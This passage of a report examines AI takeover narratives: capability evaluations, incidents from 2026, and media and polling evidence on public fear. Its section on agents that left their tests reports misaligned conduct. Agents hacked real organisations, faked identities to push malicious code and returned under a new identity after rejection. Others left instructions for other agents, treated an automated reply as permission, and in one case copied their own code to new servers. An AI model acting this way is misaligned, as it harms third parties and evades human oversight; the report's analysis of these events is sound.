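The report concluded in February that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but nowhere near enough to cause it. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) lost track of long tasks and often couldn't get round unexpected obstacles. They couldn't reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed the identity checks needed to rent them, though in one laboratory study a model did copy what it took to be its own code to new servers. The UK's AI Security Institute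 (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had already found rapid gains in such skills, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Some experts quoted in the safety report believe AI will never have the capabilities for loss of control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others find even human extinction plausible.

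More recent tests of hacking ability suggest that the February judgement is out of date, at least for computer networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would take. It estimates that the length of task an AI could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase a year. The two newest models were ahead of that trend.

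Industrial control systems matter more to the takeover plot than office networks because they open valves, run motors and trip circuit breakers. AISI's Cooling Tower exercise simulates a seven-step attack on such a system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. No model had solved it until a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. But the exercise used a small network with no defenders, and the AI began with access to it.

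In October the consulting firm Booz Allen reported a test on real equipment in its Virginia laboratory, which imitates a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, working controllers and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes how AI models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. In one run a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test a model took over the arm and moved it, although the rules made the models wait for a person's approval before any physical action. Mostly the models did what a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster. Simple local protections sometimes delayed them. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a setting on the equipment itself prevented a motor from starting.

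AISI's hardest exercise, Zero Energy, followed in December. It took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had not previously seen models carry out original security research on their own. It believes that these two can probably do more than it has reported, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

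The test is only partial evidence about takeover. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and provided no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also much smaller and simpler than most organisations' networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

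These results support part of the second step. Machines can increasingly get into the computers that run physical equipment. Help Net Security reports that in the six months before October, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI. Causing such damage is much easier than gaining lasting control of a city, which requires keeping its engineers out or making them obey.

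### Agents that left their tests

The incidents of 2026 concern a different step in the story, because the agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July it disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its tests of hacking ability (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

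Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into three organisations' systems because a test environment was mistakenly connected to the open internet. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened files that weren't public.

Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* describes a single challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July, giving agents internet access and disabling some safeguards. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those instances and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. After a human reviewer rejected the code, the agent came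 back under another identity. One agent also left public instructions for other agents to find, and some agents followed them.

All of these agents were misaligned, but they weren't necessarily rebelling. The agents in AISI's test were trying to solve a difficult problem, and they treated other people and their computers as a means to that end. Their final goals were very ordinary, and they didn't need to want power to take access that nobody had given them. This is close to what the argument about instrumental goals predicts.

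The test conditions make this less alarming but don't fully explain it. The testers had asked the agents to hack something, often with safeguards switched off, and a very hard problem may lead an agent to try unusual methods. AISI found the problem's difficulty an incomplete explanation for its own incident, because some agents used a harmful method even when they had instructions for solving the problem as intended. It also found no clear sign that agents would behave this way outside tests, and couldn't tell whether they had recognised that they were dealing with real people.

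AISI later studied the behaviour in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. With clearer instructions, such attacks still happened occasionally. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. AISI's main doubt about the results is that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

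The fourth step, in which attempts to stop the machine fail, has much less support. AISI's monitoring system caught its agents about three days after the first incident, and testers quickly worked out what had happened. But software can work without rest, and a more capable system might have made better use of those three days. None of the published accounts describes an agent that took over a power or food system, or that tried to hold on to what it had gained. The incidents therefore provide no evidence about the fifth step, or about whether a machine will come to surpass people in nearly all intellectual work.

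### Running power, food and cities without people

Of RAND's four requirements, the ability to survive without human maintainers is the furthest from being met. The Sociable quotes the team's conclusion that if a pandemic killed enough people, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". Skynet should have had the same problem, since it too would have needed people to maintain its infrastructure.

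People, by contrast, can run parts of a grid without computers. In December 2015 hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, and E-ISAC, through which North American utilities share warnings. The attackers had also damaged equipment for remote control, so crews had to keep working by hand. Crews could respond in the same way to a machine that controlled a grid only through its computers.

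This defence depends on people keeping the manual switches and the skill to use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of doctors whose ability to detect tumours unaided had fallen by 6 per cent three months after they began working with AI support. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Neither study involved power engineers, and a small loss of skill in one hospital task is far from the helplessness in Forster's story. But both point towards takeover by dependence. A utility that no longer trained its staff to work by hand would also lose some of its protection against takeover by force.

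A machine that still needs human engineers has to keep them fed, which limits how it can use the threat of a blackout. The threat is powerful because milking, milling, pumping water and keeping food cold all use electricity. The US Department of Agriculture advises that, without power, a closed refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about 48. Dry grain lasts for months, but a city without electricity would be short of fresh food within days. The machine can starve one city as an example, much as Colossus destroys one town, but it can't let the food supply fail everywhere until it can do without people's work.

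Robots would have to replace that work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, with 542,000 installed that year. In *AI 2027*, special zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, about 22 times the 2024 installation rate. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a task in a factory built around them. Repairing a flooded substation is much harder, because each job is different and the repairer has to reach the site first.

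In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The Booz Allen test makes that easier to believe, because a model took control of a robot arm it had found on its own. But hijacked robots can still do only the jobs they are built for.

Critics of takeover stories multiply the probabilities of the steps, and the same can be done for the repairs a robot economy would need. Suppose there are a hundred essential kinds of repair, and robots have a 99 per cent chance of managing each. Their chance of managing all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. One missing skill, such as making a certain bearing or cleaning a certain filter, could eventually stop a chip factory. A defender of the stories can reply that these chances aren't independent, since a machine that could solve 99 of the problems could probably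 solve the last one. It could also stockpile spare parts while it worked on the solution. Nobody has publicly shown robots running and repairing the whole chain from mines to power stations and chip factories, so there is no good evidence about how long that would take.

This difficulty is most serious for stories in which a machine attacks early. RAND has run an exercise in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies, but the AI would still need people to maintain them. If people willingly work for a machine, it can take control long before robots can replace them. *AI 2027* avoids the problem by having paid workers build the robot factories under AI direction, years before the machines kill anyone.

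## How common the takeover story is in fiction and news

Researchers have tried to measure how many stories about AI are takeover stories by sorting books and films into types and by counting what newspapers print. A science fiction fan's list of takeover stories can't show this, because it leaves out the stories with other plots. The results matter most for cultivation theory, because years of films and newspapers can shape people's view of AI only if they keep repeating much the same picture.

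### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* describes four pairs of hope and fear, which Cave and Dihal drew from a mixture of fiction and nonfiction. Only two of the pairs roughly match takeover by dependence or by force.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
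| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

In each pair, a hope tends to become a fear when people lose control. Someone who replaces a failing body with machinery might live for centuries but be unable to stop the machinery from changing who they are. Forster's Machine brings Vashti everything she wants, and she hardly misses other people. Williamson's humanoids offer a life free of work, but people become obsolete once nobody can send the humanoids away.

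A takeover by force is a successful uprising. The weapons that people give machines in the hope of dominance can also be used in an uprising, as when Colossus threatens America with America's own missiles.

Adding up the works in these two categories would probably overstate how common the takeover story is. Some uprisings fail, and a story about obsolescence can follow one man who loses his job to a robot without anyone losing control of civilisation.

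Cave and Dihal chose their 300 works to categorise some of the fundamental hopes and fears about AI, not to measure how often each occurs. Suppose 100 of the works had been about uprisings. If the 300 were a random sample of all stories about AI, we could estimate that about a third of all such stories are about uprisings, give or take 5 percentage points. That margin doesn't apply to works chosen to study themes. For example, if stories about uprisings are more likely to become famous, a search for famous works would find too many of them, and surveying 3,000 works in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

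### Why the same few pictures keep appearing

A 2018 Royal Society report argued that a few similar stories dominated both entertainment and public debate about AI, leaving little room for others. Most of these stories gave AI a human body, and most were either wildly hopeful or melodramatically grim.

The report gives several practical reasons for this. Films need actors, and the easiest way to put a machine in a human drama is to have a person play it. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. Lana Wachowski, one of the directors of *The Matrix*, said that "originality cannot be economically modelled." Newspapers short of time and money reuse familiar pictures, and many in Britain have used the Terminator to illustrate articles about AI safety. An article with that picture needn't describe a takeover, so counting pictures would also give a misleading total of takeover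 stories.

The report mentions exceptions, including Forster's Machine and the Minds, the benevolent machines that govern society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Its conclusions come from four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018, so they are informed opinion rather than a count. The closest thing to a count was the analysis of film subtitles, drawn from a collection of over 100,000. But a film in which people keep control of their machines could contain the same words about control as one in which they lose it.

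The experts also met before ChatGPT existed, and the report could then describe much of what the stories showed as decades or centuries away. Since the incidents of 2026, a reporter who writes about a machine escaping its makers' control may be covering a real, recent event.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

The Royal Society report called for wider studies of news coverage because earlier work, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had looked only at the *New York Times*. Fast and Horvitz found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" in more than 3 million articles published from 1986 to mid-2016. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was and mark any hopes or concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was losing control of powerful AI,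 with Skynet as an example.

Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years, but the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Both were possible because fear of losing control was rare to begin with. The workers marked it only 231 times, fewer than eight times a year on average.

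Some of those 231 mentions are probably mistakes. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if at least one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected were wrong. Requiring two workers to mark the concern removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. If the one-worker rule had the same error rate for loss of control, about 185 of the mentions were real. The upward trend would remain unless the workers made more mistakes with recent articles.

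The count doesn't show how much of the increase came from fiction. One of the articles, from 2009, was about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The paper's two measures of fiction also followed different trends. The link between AI articles and the newspaper's keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, but discussion of AI's role in fiction grew over the whole period.

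### Headlines and articles since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles that the most visited free English-language news sites published in the six months before and after the release. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the release. Articles also linked AI more closely with dangers and risks, and gave experts and political leaders a more central place.

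Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, grouped 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 by theme. They classed 248, or 37 per cent, as warnings of "impending danger", and another 26 per cent as explanations of what AI is or does. Only 13 per cent were about positive uses, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

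The share of headlines about takeover may be much lower than 37 per cent. The danger theme includes a headline about robots taking people's jobs as well as one reporting Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". Headlines can also be more dramatic than their articles, because editors write them to attract attention.

The months Roe and Perkins chose were also unusual. They found five times as many AI headlines in May as in January. According to a University of Nottingham blog post, AI as an existential risk had become a major talking point in the British press by the end of May. The post describes a cartoon in which a man in a pub says that if AI could kill everyone within two years, people can at least stop worrying about climate change.

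Studies of whole articles over a longer period suggest that existential risk is a fairly small part of the coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the negative impacts of AI that each article described. Only 38 per cent of the articles yielded any. Existential risks ranked fifth of the six kinds of risk in the resulting list, behind, in order, societal risks, risks to legal rights, unsafe content and risks to how people think, and ahead of only environmental risks.

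That ranking depends on how the researchers defined the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, covered six countries over the same period but used a different list of risks, which combined environmental and socioeconomic harms into one category. That category came first, although environmental harm ranked last when listed separately, so fifth place for existential risk is not a very firm result either. The team also left out most of the articles it found, largely because they were behind paywalls or no longer online, and newspapers that charge their readers may cover AI differently.

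British evidence on whether politics affects the coverage is mixed. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen studied 760 British articles and found that right-leaning papers concentrated on economics and national security, while left-leaning ones wrote more about discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins found warnings of danger in papers of every leaning, with no difference in how the papers used those warnings. In the United States, Allaham and his colleagues found that right-leaning outlets wrote most about people misusing AI and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental harm, so neither group focused mainly on machines seizing power.

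### Slow down or speed up

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. They used a computer program to find topics by grouping words that appeared in similar contexts, which can reveal fears that a preset list would miss. They then read the texts most typical of each topic. They also carried out 57 interviews with people who work in AI, in 2021 and 2023.

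Researchers identified three main debates about AI: whether it comes from experts designing it or from abilities that emerge as systems grow, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. The people they interviewed used ideas from these debates partly to keep up with the news and to explain AI to friends and family.

A typical takeover story supports the views that AI can develop abilities nobody planned, that it can have a mind of its own, and that its development should be slowed. People can hold any of these views without believing in a takeover. Someone may want to slow AI down to save jobs, for instance, so the number of articles about slowing AI down is a poor substitute for the number about takeover.

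Few researchers have counted how often the takeover story appears. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horvathova noted that earlier work had examined how the media portray AI in general, but not existential risk. The news counts described here stop by October 2024, so they can't show how the incidents of 2026 changed coverage. A new count would need to separate reports of real agents escaping their tests from stories about machines taking over the world.

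### How far this is an English-language pattern

The takeover story began in Czech, with Čapek's *R.U.R.*, but the best-known evidence about how common such stories are comes from Britain and America. Stories elsewhere may be different.

Japan provides the clearest contrast. According to the Royal Society report, Japanese stories also usually give AI a body, but they present it as a friend or a tool more often than as a servant. Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968, is friendly. People operate Tetsujin-28, a robot from a 1956 comic, by remote control, so it can't decide to rebel. Doraemon, a plump blue robot cat, is the most common symbol of intelligent machines in Japan, as the Terminator is in Britain.

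This comparison of Western and Japanese fiction uses a few famous characters rather than a sample of each country's stories. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's announcement accompanying the report, goes further and describes Western portrayals as predominantly "hyper-aggressive", but the workshops didn't count Western and Japanese stories. Japanese audiences can also watch *The Terminator*, so Western and Japanese writers may differ more in what they produce than their audiences do in what they see.

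There is less evidence for India and China. The six-country study found that Indian and Israeli outlets gave much less of their AI coverage to socioeconomic and environmental risks than outlets in the other four countries did. But it covered only articles in English, so it left out India's Hindi, Bengali and Tamil newspapers. Anthis and colleagues included *China Daily*, an English-language newspaper that is a poor guide to what people read in Chinese. In 2018 researchers planned workshops on AI stories in Japan, Singapore, China, South Asia, Africa and South America, according to slides published by the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. Workshops can reveal stories that English-speaking researchers don't know about, but they can't establish how common those stories are.

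Researchers at Manchester and Groningen compared AI coverage in the *New York Times* with coverage in two newspapers in other languages, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that the coverage was more critical of AI than people had assumed. However, a critical article may be about bias or the power of technology companies rather than takeover.

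### Why a count can't reveal what people believe

A list of works gives the same weight to a film that almost nobody saw as to one that millions saw, so *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *The Terminator* would each count once. Weighting films by ticket sales would help, but ticket sales measure only cinema attendance.

A count of how often people discuss existential risk also includes people who reject the takeover story. *Why They Disagree* extracted 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American programme popular with AI researchers. Of these, 209 (about 11 per cent) were about existential risk, with 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, while Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, called the catastrophic risks overstated.

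Fast and Horvitz used the *New York Times* as a stand-in for public opinion. They tried to check this choice by training a program to recognise mentions of loss of control in the newspaper's paragraphs, then running it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit. Such mentions rose on Reddit too. But Reddit users may have been reacting to the newspaper, or both may have been reacting to the same events, and a post about Skynet may be a joke. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots* (2019) instead asked people in Britain how far they accept such stories.

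## What surveys and interviews show about audiences

Researchers have to ask people what they believe, because counts of films and articles show only which stories people could have come across. Pollsters who ask about the same fear in different words get very different answers.

### How many people fear an AI catastrophe

Since 2023 the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In November 2023, 43 per cent of the 1,989 adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in a survey of 1,112 citizens that June (YouGov, 2025). It was 45 per cent in YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026.

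The two latest surveys each have a margin of error of about four points, so the change from 43 to 45 per cent could easily be due to chance. The share who were very concerned was 18 per cent in both November 2023 and April 2026.

Other pollsters have found both much less fear and much more. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll for the American magazine The Argument in which 27 per cent of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the results of a September poll by the research firm Public First for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure, 73 per cent.

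| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 US citizens | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered US voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico (The Blaze) | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
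| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

(The questions in the table are paraphrases.)

A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty may be very concerned about it and still not call it likely. This probably explains much of the gap between YouGov's 45 per cent and The Argument's 27 per cent. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called YouGov's question ambiguous. If people answered only according to how bad extinction would be, nearly everyone ought to say they are very concerned.

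Quinnipiac asked about a milder event than YouGov did, because a threat to people's survival does not necessarily kill them. The phrase "could potentially threaten" also makes it easier to agree. YouGov let people answer "not sure", and 18 per cent did, while only about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Of those who gave YouGov an opinion, 54 per cent (45 out of 83) were concerned. The "not sure" answers therefore account for nearly a third of the gap between the two polls. The rest could come from the wording or from events between April and September.

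Totals also depend on which answers a pollster adds together. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63 per cent of Americans think AI could destroy humanity one day. That total includes the 26 per cent who saw only a moderate risk, and falls to 37 per cent without them.

Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to the Ukrainian news site irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55 and 65 per cent of people in each of these countries and the United States saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a somewhat smaller share than among Americans.

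Some of this fear may not be specifically about AI. When YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, 41 per cent were concerned, almost as many as for AI. They may have been thinking of AI anyway, or of nuclear weapons. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, followed by climate change with 34 per cent. A poll that asks only about AI can't show whether people fear it more than other dangers.

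### Before and after July 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems that came to light in July 2026 don't seem to have changed opinion sharply, at least on the broad questions that pollsters asked both before and after. This suggests that people hadn't simply been waiting for something real to happen before they worried.

The best comparison is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that 55 per cent of 1,397 adults expected more harm in mid-March, up 11 points from a year earlier. In September the share was 53 per cent, so the large rise came before the incidents.

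In a September poll of 1,277 adults by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Two samples of that size could easily differ by three points through chance alone.

The most careful study ended too early to answer the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed the same 1,241 Americans in February and March and again in June and July, so a change in who took part can't explain a change in their answers. In the full samples, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a difference too small to count as a real fall. But the second round finished on 19 July, when news of the incidents had barely begun to spread.

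In the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent. Opinion about AI can evidently change fast, but this change was about buildings that people might soon have to live beside, and their broader expectations stayed about the same.

None of these questions mentions extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern about this in 2023 and in the late summer of 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44. Some of the increase among liberals may have come before July.

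Politics is a more likely cause of this split between liberals and conservatives than films, because both groups have been able to watch the same *Terminator* films for decades. President Trump favours fast AI development, and people often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. The films could still have contributed if liberals became more willing to believe a story that both groups already knew.

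The size of the political gap also depends on the question asked. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. In Politico's poll a few days earlier, 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, though more people on the left saw a significant risk.

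By September, warnings had also come from inside the industry. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger to humanity, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. These polls can't show how much of September's concern came from the incidents, how much from the warnings, and how much from films that the news brought back to mind.

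### What people worry about more

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent said they were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Most takeover stories are about the second concern.

People are also much less concerned about extinction than about more familiar harms. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18 per cent were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63 per cent about misleading deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) and 45 per cent about the replacement of human jobs. In the same survey, 57 per cent were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 49 per cent about growing human dependence on technology. Both changes resemble the early stages of takeover by dependence, but a parent who thinks children spend too long on their phones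 might give the same answer about dependence without expecting machines to rule people.

Many people accept the first step of the takeover plot. In the same survey, 54 per cent said AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. Fewer were concerned about extinction, so some of the 54 per cent must have been unconcerned about it.

Fear of extinction also seems to have little effect on which issues voters treat as urgent. In The Argument's poll, 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. About 27 per cent thought extinction likely. Jain reports that 25 per cent thought it likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) and about 5 per cent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Given the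 rounding, there may be no difference.

Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change very quickly. He compares this to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little sign of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022.

People can support rules on AI without fearing extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival. At least 13 per cent of respondents must therefore have supported the standards for some other reason.

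### Do people who see more of these stories worry more?

Polls about fear of AI seldom ask which films people have seen. The studies that do connect stories with belief are mostly older and smaller, and researchers disagree about what they show. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, report that some scholars think hostile, clichéd portrayals strongly and directly affect public opinion, while others think audiences are fully aware that they are watching fiction.

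Cave, Coughlan and Dihal measured how familiar the stories were in a nationally representative British survey, published before ChatGPT existed. They showed respondents the four hopes and four fears about AI that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and nonfiction. People knew the ideas about automation best, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. Only two of the eight ideas, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. The other two hopes were that AI would fulfil people's desires and that it would give them power over others. A quarter of the respondents thought that AI meant robots.

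This survey shows that people in Britain knew the takeover idea and disliked it. It doesn't show that they learned to dislike it from fiction, since anyone would have an obvious reason to be uneasy on first hearing that a machine may become more powerful than people.

In a national sample of more than 1,500 American adults, Liang and Lee (2017) found more fear of autonomous robots and AI among people who had seen more science fiction. Nader and colleagues (2024) surveyed Americans and found that those who thought films and television portrayed AI realistically were more likely to imagine it as an apocalyptic robot or an emotional partner than as a means of surveillance or a replacement for workers. Banks found a very weak link between the robot characters people remembered and their ideas about robots, which counts against a simple version of cultivation theory.

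Bode and colleagues (2024) studied how people in France, India, Japan and the United States imagine AI. Vicsek and Pinter cite this work as evidence that Western culture influences these ideas around the world, though the ideas have more distinctive local features in some Asian countries. If so, counting the stories a country produces is a poor way to learn which stories its people know.

Causation could run in either direction in these correlations, because people who already fear AI may seek out films about it. It could also run either way in the result from Nader and colleagues, since someone who already expects a robot apocalypse has good reason to call a film about one realistic.

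A third factor can also produce a correlation when neither thing affects the other. Age is an example. In the Annenberg survey's second round, 47 per cent of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 per cent of the younger group and 20 per cent of the older group watch a lot of science fiction, and that it has no effect on any of them. In a sample with equal numbers from the two groups, young people would make up three-quarters of the heavy viewers but only a third of the light viewers. The shares expecting a negative effect would then be

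heavy viewers: ¾ × 47 + ¼ × 30 ≈ 43 per cent
light viewers: ⅓ × 47 + ⅔ × 30 ≈ 36 per cent.

A researcher would find a gap of seven points between heavy and light viewers, although the films had done nothing.

Researchers can adjust for age, education and anything else they have measured, but not for differences they didn't ask about. An unmeasured difference could also hide a real effect. Vicsek and Pinter, citing Liang and Lee, note that younger and better-educated people may fear AI less. If those people also watch more science fiction, a simple comparison would understate its effect on fear.

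The use of AI tools raises the same problem. In an older poll, YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who used AI tools often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. Using the tools might frighten people, or people who think AI is very powerful might have a reason both to use it and to fear it. Yet in YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27 per cent expected it to be bad. Similarly, keen readers of science fiction may both enjoy stories about superintelligence and take the danger more seriously because they find such a machine easy to believe in.

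Experiments that decide at random who sees a story avoid these problems.

### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students, aged 19 to 23, at universities in Budapest to learn what they pictured when they thought about AI. Polls can't show this because respondents only choose an answer. The first 30 interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Vicsek and Pinter excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

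The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad long-term future involving AI and robots, and a very good one, without considering how likely either was. They asked separately what the student expected to happen, so a student could describe a robot war in detail and also say it would never happen.

Most students found bad futures easy to describe. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant, including one who simply answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked for a bad future.

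Their dark futures included uprisings, dictatorship by machines, and people becoming unnecessary or losing touch with one another. These are close to the fears that Cave and Dihal found in the 300 works they studied. One student imagined machines taking over because people had come to depend on them, and compared this to the film *Wall-E*, in which people have nothing useful left to do.

The students found good futures much harder to describe. One said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country more secure, but didn't describe the society itself. Many described a slightly improved present, with robots washing dishes and houses responding to spoken commands. Only a few mentioned positive examples from science fiction. More than half of the 60 students said the bad future was easier to talk about, and a smaller number said the good one was. Vicsek and Pinter suspect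 that some who chose the good future were expressing hope rather than reporting which they had found easier.

People can imagine a terrible future with AI in detail but have only a vague idea of a good one, a difference called the AI futures imagination gap. This is because the culture around them supplies many detailed stories about terrible futures and few about good ones. A student who wants to describe a machine takeover can borrow a plot and characters from existing stories, but one who wants to describe a happy society in a hundred years has to make most of it up.

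Despite the gap, most students thought highly negative futures were unlikely, or possible only in a milder form and perhaps 100 to 200 years away. They thought moderately good futures, with robots helping around the house, were more achievable. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and only six thought it was entirely unrealistic. The most common view was that the films contain some truth but exaggerate it. Like the Royal Society report, several students explained that a film needs conflict to attract an audience.

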